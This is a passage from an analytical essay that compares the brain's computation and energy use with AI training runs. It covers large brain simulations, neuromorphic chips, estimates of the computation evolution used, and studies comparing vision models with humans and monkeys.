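Memory access matters when comparing the brain's rate with a chip's advertised speed. Cannell estimates that a GPU can do 100 to 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. A chip running a single copy of a brain-like network might therefore reach less than 1% of its advertised speed.

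Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report a result close to this. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used 18,432 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, each with a peak of 1.206e14 FLOP/s:

18,432 × 1.206e14 ≈ 2.2e18 FLOP/s

The simulation sustained 2.44e16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of that peak. Each spike has to reach thousands of synapses scattered through memory, and each synapse needs only a little arithmetic once the program has found it.

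### Simulating a brain and matching it

Simulations like CerebroSim reproduce the activity of brain cells. Matching a brain means performing the same tasks, which may take a very different amount of computation. Several teams have reported how long their simulations take to advance the model by one second:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
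| Cat visual cortex | 1.6 billion | 0.89 trillion | 147,456 processors | about 643 s at one spike per second |
| General network (2013) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,482 s |
| Vision areas of a macaque monkey (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | JUSUF cluster, 32 GPUs | about 15 s |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | about 32 s |

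The first two rows come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a similar simulator. The macaque result comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). For the mouse, Feng and colleagues give the size of the model and the machine, and *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post, gives the speed.

The macaque and mouse models have almost the same number of synapses, but the macaque model ran on 32 GPUs, while the mouse model used more than 90% of the nodes in Fugaku, which has 158,976 in total (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The models differ mainly in how they represent neurons. The macaque model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. The mouse model divides each neuron into a tree of interacting compartments, so it also computes what happens inside the cell.

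The Fugaku team estimated its program's speed at 7.31e15 FLOP/s, which gives the cost of a simulated second:

7.31e15 × 32 ≈ 2.3e17 FLOP

If the average synapse receives one spike per second, the model handles 2.6e10 synaptic operations per second. The simulation then uses about 9 million FLOP for each synaptic operation, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. At that ratio, a human brain with 1e14 synaptic operations per second would require about 1e21 FLOP/s to simulate by this method at this level of detail. Performing the same tasks as the brain may take far less computation.

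Scientists have good reasons to simulate brains in detail. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, researchers can use the mouse model to study how seizures spread or what happens in a disease. Feng and colleagues likewise compare a normal brain with an epileptic one. In both cases the researchers are studying the cells themselves, so a program that produced the same behaviour by other means would be useless to them.

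These simulations could also give too low a figure, because they leave out most of what makes a brain capable. Feng and colleagues draw the strengths of their synapses at random and keep them fixed, since they consider the evidence too thin to model learning across a whole brain. This also saves memory, because their program can discard a synapse and regenerate it from the same random seed when a spike arrives. In a smaller test, regeneration and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regeneration wouldn't work for a brain that had learned, because its synapses would contain information that isn't in the seed.

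Golosio and colleagues used random connections for their largest run, which had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer. A randomly connected network takes about as much computing as a trained one of the same size and activity, but it can't do anything useful.

The network that Golosio and colleagues ran on Leonardo had about 1% of the cortex's 20 billion neurons. Their figure for the German supercomputer JUPITER, 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, is an extrapolation from memory use. To make such projections, they had four processes each build its share of a much larger network without the rest, so no spikes travelled through the full network. Reports about JUPITER have made this work sound more advanced than it is. Futurism's *Computer Brain*, for example, says the team showed that a network with 20 billion neurons could run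 on JUPITER.

The physicist Jared Kaplan, another of Carlsmith's advisers, didn't think that matching the brain would take as much computation as a detailed biophysical simulation. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, he says that the information passing between synapses probably reveals most of the brain's computation. If he is right, the mouse simulation uses nearly all of its FLOP on processes that a capable program could leave out.

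### Machines built for spikes

Neuromorphic computers are designed to work more like brains. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, which avoids much of the waste of running a sparse network on an ordinary chip. Their makers often advertise speed in synaptic operations per second.

Western Sydney University announced one such machine, DeepSouth, in December 2023. The university compared its planned speed of 228 trillion (2.28e14) synaptic operations per second with estimates for the human brain. This speed is within the range of 1e13 to 1e15 that Carlsmith uses for the brain's synaptic operations per second, and the comparison requires no conversion to FLOP.

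But a machine can reach that speed with random weights, as the large simulations do. The figure measures how much spike traffic the hardware can handle. To match a person, DeepSouth would also need the right connections and weights, and nobody knows how to produce them. Running it for 1e9 seconds would total 2.3e23 synaptic operations, about the same as a human lifetime, but the machine would learn nothing if its weights never changed.

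### Could most of the brain's operations be redundant?

Engineers can often remove many of an artificial network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which is called pruning. They can also train a smaller network to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. Critics of Cannell's argument suspect that much of the brain is redundant in the same way. They argue that even if every synapse performs the equivalent of a multiplication, the synapses may work together inefficiently, so human thinking may need far fewer than 1e15 operations per second.

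Cannell answers that natural selection has put the brain under strong pressure to save energy. He estimates that brain tissue uses about ten times as much power per unit volume as the rest of the body, so an animal that could think equally well with fewer synapses would need less food. The brain also prunes some of its synapses early in life. Cannell adds that the critics' objection applies equally to a GPU. A badly designed network wastes most of the chip's arithmetic, but people still describe the chip by the number of operations it can perform.

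The comparison with a GPU is fair for describing hardware, but less helpful to a forecaster who wants to know how much computation a task needs. Selection for energy efficiency is evidence that the brain doesn't waste most of its operations, but a brain also has to grow from a limited set of genes, keep working when cells die, and rely on noisy parts. Some synapses may exist only because of these constraints.

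Redundancy is a stronger objection to estimates of the compute needed to run a brain-like program than to estimates of the compute needed to train one. Pruning usually happens after training, and distillation needs a larger network to imitate. These methods show that a finished skill can fit into a small program, but developers still used the compute to train the original network. And if 90% of the operations in both a brain and a model are unnecessary, the ratio between their operation counts stays the same when those operations are removed.

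### Comparing energy

Energy avoids the conversion problem because a joule is the same in a brain and a computer. At 20 watts, a brain uses

20 watts × 1e9 seconds = 2e10 joules ≈ 5.6 megawatt-hours (MWh)

David Patterson, a computer scientist at Google and Berkeley, and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, or about 230 times as much.

For more recent models, the training compute gives a rough figure. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. The 85-day run worked out earlier for Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 of these chips would take

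6,144 × 700 watts × 85 days × 24 hours ≈ 8,800 MWh

Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would take about 250,000 MWh if its chips performed like H100s at 40% utilisation. This estimate excludes cooling and the rest of the data centre's equipment.

| System | Operations (FLOP) | Energy | Energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain over 1e9 seconds, middle of range | 1e24 | 5.6 MWh | 2e-14 joules |
| GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | 1,287 MWh | 1.5e-11 joules |
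| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.84e25 | about 8,800 MWh | 1.7e-12 joules |
| Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | about 250,000 MWh | 1.8e-12 joules |

GPT-3 ranks below the brain in operations but far above it in energy. The ranking changes because energy use depends on the hardware's efficiency as well as the amount of computation. The H100 uses about a ninth as much energy per FLOP as the chips that trained GPT-3. Training the same model on H100s would take about 150 MWh, and the model would be just as capable. Energy is therefore a poor substitute for operations in measuring how much computation an ability requires.

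The brain clearly uses less energy in total than a large training run, but how much less it uses per operation, as compared in the last column, depends on what counts as an operation. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain is nearly 90 times as efficient per operation as the H100s in the Nemotron run. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it would be no more efficient than they are, and at Cannell's dense figure of 1e16 it would be almost 900 times as efficient. Cannell's own comparison, 10 watts for the brain against about 300 for a GPU with similar throughput, gives a factor of 30.

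In February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a question, because training a human also takes about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He thought it fairer to compare energy per answer after training, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, replied that he didn't want to see a technology equated with a human being.

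Food supplies the whole body, which uses about 100 watts on average, or roughly 17 MWh over 20 years. That is three times the brain's figure but only about a seventy-fifth of the energy used to train GPT-3. Altman's comparison therefore doesn't show that training a model takes little energy compared with raising one person. However, a developer can copy a trained model and use it for billions of answers, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

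His claim about individual answers is more plausible. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8.1e15 FLOP to produce 10,000 tokens. At 1.7e-12 joules per FLOP, that is about 14,000 joules, the energy a brain uses in nearly 12 minutes. The real figure is probably several times higher, because chips spend more of their time fetching weights when generating text than when training. Even so, the model would use less energy than the brain of a person who took several hours over the same answer, but more than the brain of someone who already knew the answer and could give it in a minute.

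## Does a training run correspond to a lifetime or to evolution?

Estimates of a brain's lifetime compute normally start at birth, but a newborn's brain has already been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. An artificial network usually starts with random weights, so its training may have to produce some of what brains inherit through evolution, as well as what a child learns.

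Whether we compare a training run to a lifetime or to evolution matters far more than any uncertainty about synapses. At the middle of Carlsmith's range, a human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP over a lifetime. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on when very capable AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 1e41 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as a lifetime, but only about 5e-15 times as much as evolution.

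### Two analogies

A LessWrong post about the efficiency of brains and computers treats pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, as the counterpart of evolution. It matches GPT-3 with a bee, because both perform about 1e12 operations per second, and estimates that evolution used 1e38 to 1e44 FLOP to produce social insects. GPT-3's training used about 3e23 FLOP, so by this estimate evolution used 3e14 to 3e20 times as much. But computing at a similar rate doesn't make a bee and GPT-3 equal achievements, since a bee can fly and find its way home while GPT-3 can write essays.

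In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level ability), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning. He compares the genome to the training code, and evolution to the engineers who write it.

| In biology | If pretraining does evolution's work | If the genome resembles code |
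|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Pretraining | Research by engineers |
| Genome | Pretrained weights | Training code |
| Lifetime of learning | Fine-tuning and learning from the prompt | Training run |
| Compute to set beside the main run | 1e41 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP |

Byrnes points out that researchers have written the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He compares them to the people who built flying machines, who studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines and keeping the ones that flew best. He thinks this makes sense because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier that has to know what trucks look like. In his view, search suits learning algorithms less well, because they rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to test on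 a supercomputer.

GPT-3 is a partial counterexample. It can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so pretraining produced a system that can learn, as evolution did. Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI, because people keep updating what they know while they work on a problem. Newer models that write long chains of reasoning can build on intermediate results, although their weights still don't change. This weakens his objection.

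### How much can a genome specify?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the whole genome holds 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Using the figure of 4.7 bits per synapse from Bartol and colleagues, the strengths of the brain's synapses hold far more:

1e14 synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7e14 bits, about 80,000 times the genome

1e15 synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7e15 bits, about 800,000 times the genome

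The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation in 2019 for the wiring alone. Picking one target among 1e11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of 1e14 connections would take 3.7e15 bits. The genome is too small to hold such a list, so it has to encode much shorter rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The genome's small size counts against treating it as a set of pretrained weights. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, over 1,000 times as much as the genome. Most of what an adult knows in detail must come from experience. In this respect, the genome is more like training code, which can define a transformer and its training procedure in a few hundred lines, excluding standard software libraries.

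But a short genetic rule can set a very large number of synapses. For example, a rule that connects nearby neurons with similar responses could apply all over the visual cortex. Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate in this sense, and that animals also inherit brain structures that help them learn quickly. He thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for the training of artificial networks as "supervised learning". His argument gives some support to both analogies. The bottleneck limits how much information evolution could pass on, which supports the comparison with a lifetime, but innate behaviour shows that the inherited information matters a great deal, which supports the comparison with evolution.

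The size of a genome is also a poor measure of the abilities it provides. Mice and humans have genomes of almost the same size. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that much of our own genome has nothing to do with intelligence. So 750 megabytes is an upper limit on what a newborn inherits through its genes. It doesn't measure how much computation evolution needed to find those genes, because even a short rule can be very hard to discover.

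### Animals that can see at birth

The lifetime analogy is hardest to apply to newborn animals that can already see, because a network with random weights can't judge depth at all. In 1960, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described an experiment in which they put animals on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other, both covered with glass. Chicks less than a day old avoided the deep side, as did lambs and young goats that had only just learned to stand.

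David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of very young kittens that had not yet seen patterns and found neurons that already responded to edges at particular angles. Image classifiers develop similar edge detectors in their early layers, but only by training on pictures. For this part of vision, training does what evolution and early development had already done for the kittens.

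However, an ability that is present at birth can still be partly learned. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina and give the visual cortex patterns to learn from. The genome can therefore supply practice material as well as wiring rules. Counting a lifetime from conception would include this learning, but the extra nine months would add only 2.4e7 seconds to the usual 1e9, or about 2%.

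Later stages of vision seem to depend more on experience. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces. The monkeys did not develop the usual brain regions that respond mainly to faces, but did develop regions that respond to hands. People also learn to recognise cars and letters, which did not exist for almost all of our evolution.

The lifetime analogy fits the detailed contents of a visual system better than the evolution analogy does, but lifetime compute leaves out a useful head start from evolution. The 1e41 FLOP that evolution may have used is a poor measure of that head start's value. A developer can give a new vision network a similar advantage by copying the early layers of an old one, which would take far less compute than evolving them again.

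### Estimating evolution's computation

Cotra's estimate is a product of three numbers:

1e21 animals alive at a time × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The animals are nematodes, tiny worms that include *C. elegans*. She assumes that the typical ancestor had a nervous system about as small as theirs. The time is the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons appeared, or about 1.9e16 seconds, so less rounding would give about 2e41 FLOP. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, today's 7 billion people perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 1e25, but for almost all of that time there were far fewer people, or none.

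With 302 neurons per worm, Cotra's figures imply about 3e23 neurons performing 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, counted insects instead. They took 1e19 insects and gave each one the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, which they considered generous. That makes 1e24 neurons, and they multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. They then considered several ways to model a neuron. Over a billion years, or about 3e16 seconds, their figures give the following totals:

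| Estimate | Neurons alive at a time | FLOP/s per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3e23 | 33 | 1e41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, neurons modelled in groups | 1e25 | 1 to 10 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 1e25 | 1,000 | 3e44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1e25 | 1.2e6 | 4e47 |

Most of the spread comes from the model of the neuron, as it does for the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom themselves report a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, which is the speed a computer would need to repeat evolution in one year. This range can't be compared directly with 1e41, which is a total. The low end also seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give 1e34.

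In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast, Alexander attributes another figure, 1e45 FLOP, to her report. His earlier article gave 1e41, using 1e20 animals at 1e5 FLOP/s each. With Cotra's number of animals and length of time, a total of 1e45 would require every nematode to perform 1e8 FLOP/s, or more than 13,000 FLOP/s for each of the about 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. The later figure looks like a slip, and 1e41 is the one to use for Cotra's report.

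### Why the estimate may be too high

Evolution was not directed at intelligence, so much of the computation in the total may have been unnecessary for producing it. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which can cancel out the benefit of intelligence. Learning also benefits an animal less if it is likely to die young. Much of natural selection concerns other problems, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. An engineer could avoid all of this and use tests of intelligence that get harder in small steps.

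They couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those reductions would bring Cotra's total down to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. The last is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. With this much uncertainty, evolution's total is almost useless as an estimate of what an engineer would need.

Counting every animal may also overestimate the computation needed, because only a small fraction of the animals alive at any given time were human ancestors. The others affected our ancestors as food, rivals or predators, but a program might not have to simulate each one's whole nervous system to create the same selection pressure.

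Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which they describe as a draft, tried to find an upper limit from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted this energy to FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body and got 6e40 and 2e40, both below Cotra's figure. But the Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight, and a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule:

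1.7e17 watts × 1.9e16 seconds × 5e13 FLOP per joule ≈ 1.6e47 FLOP

The limit falls to 6e40 only if less than a millionth of the sunlight could power nervous systems. The true share is certainly small, because plants capture little of the energy and animals get only part of that. But the limit is no more reliable than the estimate of this share, so these results are weak evidence that 1e41 is too high.

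### Why it may be too low

Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment that neurons respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to training a program to play Go, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. He thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude, depending on how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. His examples range from Minecraft, which takes about 5e11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a complex atmosphere, for which he mentions a weather-simulation supercomputer that performs 6e16 FLOP/s.

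Both of those speeds are tiny compared with the 1e25 FLOP/s in Cotra's estimate, so one shared world at either level of detail would add almost nothing. The environment would add a lot of computation only if it had to be simulated in detail around each animal. Cotra allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's nervous system, so the environment would account for most of the computation if it took more than that per worm. If every worm needed a separate Minecraft world, the total would be 50 million times higher.

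Shulman and Bostrom think highly realistic surroundings are probably unnecessary. An artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature would. They also suggest a program might be able to assess an animal's abilities without simulating its brain for a whole lifetime. If they are right, fully simulating bodies and surroundings is a worst case that no developer would choose.

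### Did evolution get lucky?

Even a perfect count of the computation in Earth's evolutionary history might not tell us how much it normally takes to evolve intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours. The inhabitants of that planet might count 1e41 FLOP, but anyone who tried to repeat the process would need about a million attempts, or 1e47 FLOP. This is an observer selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to do the counting.

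Shulman and Bostrom found that how serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't tell us how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

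Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. Many more planets have observers if intelligence evolves easily, so anyone who accepts the assumption has strong reason to think that it does. But the same reasoning implies that anyone who gives even a small chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it, which many people find hard to accept.

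Without the self-indication assumption, the best evidence about how much luck evolution needs to produce intelligence comes from animals whose intelligence was not necessary for ours. Octopuses can remember things and use tools, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one crow bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals' abilities are evidence that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck.

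When similar abilities evolve in several lineages, they may still depend on the same lucky event in a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved in many different forms, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Evolution may also have been lucky in getting from abilities like a crow's to abilities like a person's. We know of no other animal that has made this step independently, though humans may have prevented others from making it by taking over the role of dominant tool user.

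### What plays the part of evolution for AI?

If a training run corresponds to a lifetime, the closest counterpart of evolution is the research that produces the architecture and training method, including the experiments and failed runs that developers discard. Based on Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, this research may use about ten times as much compute as the final runs. By Cotra's figure, evolution used about 1e17 times as much computation as a lifetime.

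Researchers need much less computation than evolution did because they can work out why an experiment failed, test an idea on a small model, and use a method from a competitor's paper the next day. They also use some of what evolution found without repeating its search. For example, studies of the visual cortex inspired the design of convolutional networks.

Their own thinking is missing from the compute total. If 10,000 researchers each work for ten years, and we count all the activity of their brains at 1e15 FLOP/s, the total is

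10,000 × 3.2e8 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 3e27 FLOP

That is about six times Grok 4's training run. Adding this to a model's training compute would be strange, but human brains, rather than chips, now do some of the work that evolution did by trial and error.

### One run, many copies

Cotra's forecast depends on copying trained models, which has no close counterpart in a lifetime or in evolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she says she estimates the cost of training a single model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were in use.

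A trained model can be copied, so its training compute can be divided among the copies. If a million copies share a training run of 5e26 FLOP, each one's share is 5e20 FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the 1e24 FLOP in a human lifetime. Educating a million people takes a million lifetimes, or 1e30 FLOP. Unlike the people, however, the copies would all start with the same knowledge and mistakes, and developers would have to use more compute to make them specialise.

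Evolution's computation is also shared, because every child inherits a genome. Dividing evolution's 1e41 FLOP among the roughly 1e11 people ever born gives 1e30 FLOP each, still a million times a lifetime's computation. But parents pass on only their genes and can't copy the synapses that store what they have learned. Some of that knowledge reaches the next generation through speech and writing, and language models also learn from the writing.

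Developers can start training a new model from an older model's weights, so the new model can inherit everything the older one stored. If they report only the compute for the new training, the total leaves out most of the computation that produced the model's abilities, just as a person's lifetime compute leaves out evolution.

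## Do equal compute budgets produce equal abilities?

Brains and AI models with similar compute totals have similar abilities on some narrow tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, but not across everything a brain can do. The strongest claim that ability follows compute comes from Jacob Cannell. In 2022, he proposed that the performance of a brain or a model is roughly proportional to

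P = C × T

where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps over which the system learns. For a model, P is its training compute, and for an animal, it is lifetime compute.

Cannell limited the claim to networks with flexible and efficient designs, whose storage grows roughly in line with the data they learn from. His list of systems includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022, which fail these conditions. They did the equivalent of about 5e28 FLOP, 5,000 times his figure for a human, and learned nothing. The conditions are reasonable, but they make the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always blame the design when a system with a large compute total performs badly.

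### Cannell's table

Cannell compared eight brains or parts of brains with nine AI models. The table shows some of them.

| System | Calculation | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee brain | 1e9 synapses × 100 per second × 1e6 seconds | 1e17 |
| AlexNet | Training compute | 5e17 |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | Scaled down from the human brain | 1e21 |
| CLIP | Training compute | 1e21 |
| Cat brain | 1.2e12 synapses × 100 per second × 2e7 seconds | 2e21 |
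| Raven brain | 2e12 synapses × 100 per second × 1e8 seconds | 2e22 |
| VPT, a program that plays Minecraft | Training compute | 5e22 |
| Human brain | 1e14 synapses × 100 per second × 1e9 seconds | 1e25 |

For most animals, the time is how long they take to mature, which makes a large difference in some rows. The raven has less than twice as many synapses as the cat, but its compute is ten times as high, mostly because it takes five times as long to mature.

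All the brain totals include Cannell's factor of 100 for sparse activity, which affects how the brains compare with the models but not with each other. At one operation per second, the bee would drop to 1e15, 500 times below AlexNet, and the human brain to 1e23, below GPT-3. The exact tie between CLIP and the monkey is also a coincidence, since CLIP's corrected total is 4e21 to 8e21.

The table has no measured ability scores. Cannell ranked the systems by his own judgement and thought the order of the whole animals was obvious. He acknowledges that comparing specialised systems, such as a Go program and a speech recogniser, is mostly meaningless. He says he chose the systems before doing any calculations, which reduces the risk that he picked the ones that fit.

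The order of the animals alone is weak evidence for the formula, because counting neurons would put the roundworm, bee, lizard, cat, raven and human in the same order without any assumption about operations or learning time. A harder test is whether AI models have about the same abilities as the brains next to them in the table. Vision is the best ability to compare, because people and models can take the same tests.

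### Naming objects

Many models now name objects in ordinary photographs as well as people do. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre tested hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a version that allows more than one correct label per picture. Five people had previously labelled 80% of the test pictures over a year. The scores of 111 networks (30%) fell within the human range, and four networks scored above it.

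Cannell's method puts human vision at about 1e24 operations, a tenth of the whole brain's total. Training CoAtNet-7, one of the largest image classifiers, took only about a fifth of that. Cannell explains the gap by suggesting that classification uses only around 10% of the neurons in the visual system, which would lower the human figure to 1e23 and make the two totals roughly equal. But the 10% figure is a guess, and whether the totals match depends on it.

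Human vision used to be much better than machine vision on distorted pictures. The usual tests add blur or noise, but models now train on billions of web images that contain both. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six new distortions that are very rare online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. In a laboratory, 19 people sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories, and 58 vision models did the same task.

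The best model and the best person did about equally well on three of the distortions, and the model did far better on the other three. People still beat every model on the most severe version of a distortion that cuts the picture into bent vertical lines. The comparison slightly favours the models because there were 58 of them and only 19 people, which gave the models more chances to get a high score. The people also saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds.

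Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one large model on about 336,000 pictures with the new distortions. Its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and on the tiles from 45.2% to 80.6%. The model had already trained on two billion images, so the fine-tuning was probably a tiny share of its total compute. Two models with almost the same P can therefore have very different abilities if only one has trained on the task.

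Even when models and people are equally accurate, they tend to fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if two observers make mistakes on the same images and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Models compared with people scored between 0 and 0.4, about the same as older, less accurate models.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) ranked 65 kinds and levels of image distortion by how much each lowered human accuracy. Models usually beat people on clear pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. When several of the models mislabeled mildly distorted pictures, their wrong labels were similar to people's. But no model matched people on which pictures were hard as closely as people matched each other. Each distortion level had only four participants, so the human results are fairly rough.

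### Does more compute make a network more like a brain?

Cannell supported his claim with studies in which artificial networks predict the activity of real neurons. He argued that brains and networks learn similar or even equivalent circuits when they train on similar data. If he is right, a more capable network should usually predict neural activity better, at least until it predicts nearly all of it.

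For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the firing of neurons in the visual system better. To measure this, researchers show the same pictures to a network and a monkey, then fit a simple formula that predicts each neuron's firing from the activity of the network's units. They test the formula on pictures left out of the fitting. Linsley and colleagues studied the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Predictions improved with accuracy until networks scored about 70% on the original ImageNet test and explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' firing. Networks more accurate than that predicted the firing less well. EVA-02, which came out in 2023 and beats people at labelling ImageNet, did no better at predicting the neurons than a small network from 2019.

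The same researchers asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. As networks became more accurate, the agreement again rose and then fell. For example, some accurate networks relied on background textures. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the networks predicted the activity of the monkey's neurons better. The decline therefore results from how developers train these networks, and they could reduce it by training them differently.

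Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested the effect of compute more directly. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the amount of data. They then scored how well each one predicted neurons in four visual areas, and how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. With C now standing for total training compute in FLOP, the fitted curves are

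Similarity to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × (C ÷ 1e13)^−0.16

Similarity in behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × (C ÷ 1e13)^−0.06

For three of the totals in Cannell's table, these give:

| Training compute | Similarity to neurons | Similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e17 FLOP | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1e25 FLOP | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The last row extrapolates the curves far beyond the size of the networks they trained. Similarity to neurons almost stops improving after 1e21 FLOP, while similarity in behaviour keeps rising slowly. The behavioural result seems to conflict with the low agreement Li and colleagues found, but Gokce and Schrimpf's test used undistorted pictures and compared which objects get confused with each other, rather than which individual pictures cause mistakes.

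In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the work to eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people, including brain scans and measurements of electrical activity at the scalp. They found a plateau in all eight, rather than the decline that Linsley and colleagues reported. CLIP and the DINO family of networks, which learn from images without labels, ended up with similar scores despite large differences in size and training data. Part of the plateau may come from the measurements, because the scores rose most when the researchers had more brain recordings to fit their formulas to.

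This evidence weakens Cannell's argument about similar circuits more than it weakens his main claim, because the formula predicts only how well a network performs, and a network can get better at a task by methods a brain doesn't use.

### Vision beyond naming

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual skills that children develop early, using 388 questions that need little language or knowledge. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a smaller pilot it was about 20% behind six-year-olds.

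Models were weakest at following paths and at imagining objects in three dimensions. When asked to follow a line through a tangle of crossings, adults got 89.5% right, Gemini 13.2% and GPT-5.2 31.6%. Some of the gap may arise because the models had to answer in words. People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture. Image and video generators that could do the same showed some promise on the tracking questions but were unreliable. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

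*KidVis* (2026) tested similar skills that six- and seven-year-olds normally have, and reported that performance did not improve in proportion to the number of parameters. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gains from scaling usually shrink as models grow. A better test would check whether scaling improved these skills less than it improved performance on other tasks.

Both sets of tests leave out a lot of everyday vision. BabyVision's questions use still images, so they don't measure how well a model can track a moving object or judge depth as it moves around a room. A program that scores very well on photographs may have learned only part of what a monkey's visual cortex can do, so it's hard to say whether CLIP's visual ability is comparable to a monkey's.

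### Bees and image classifiers

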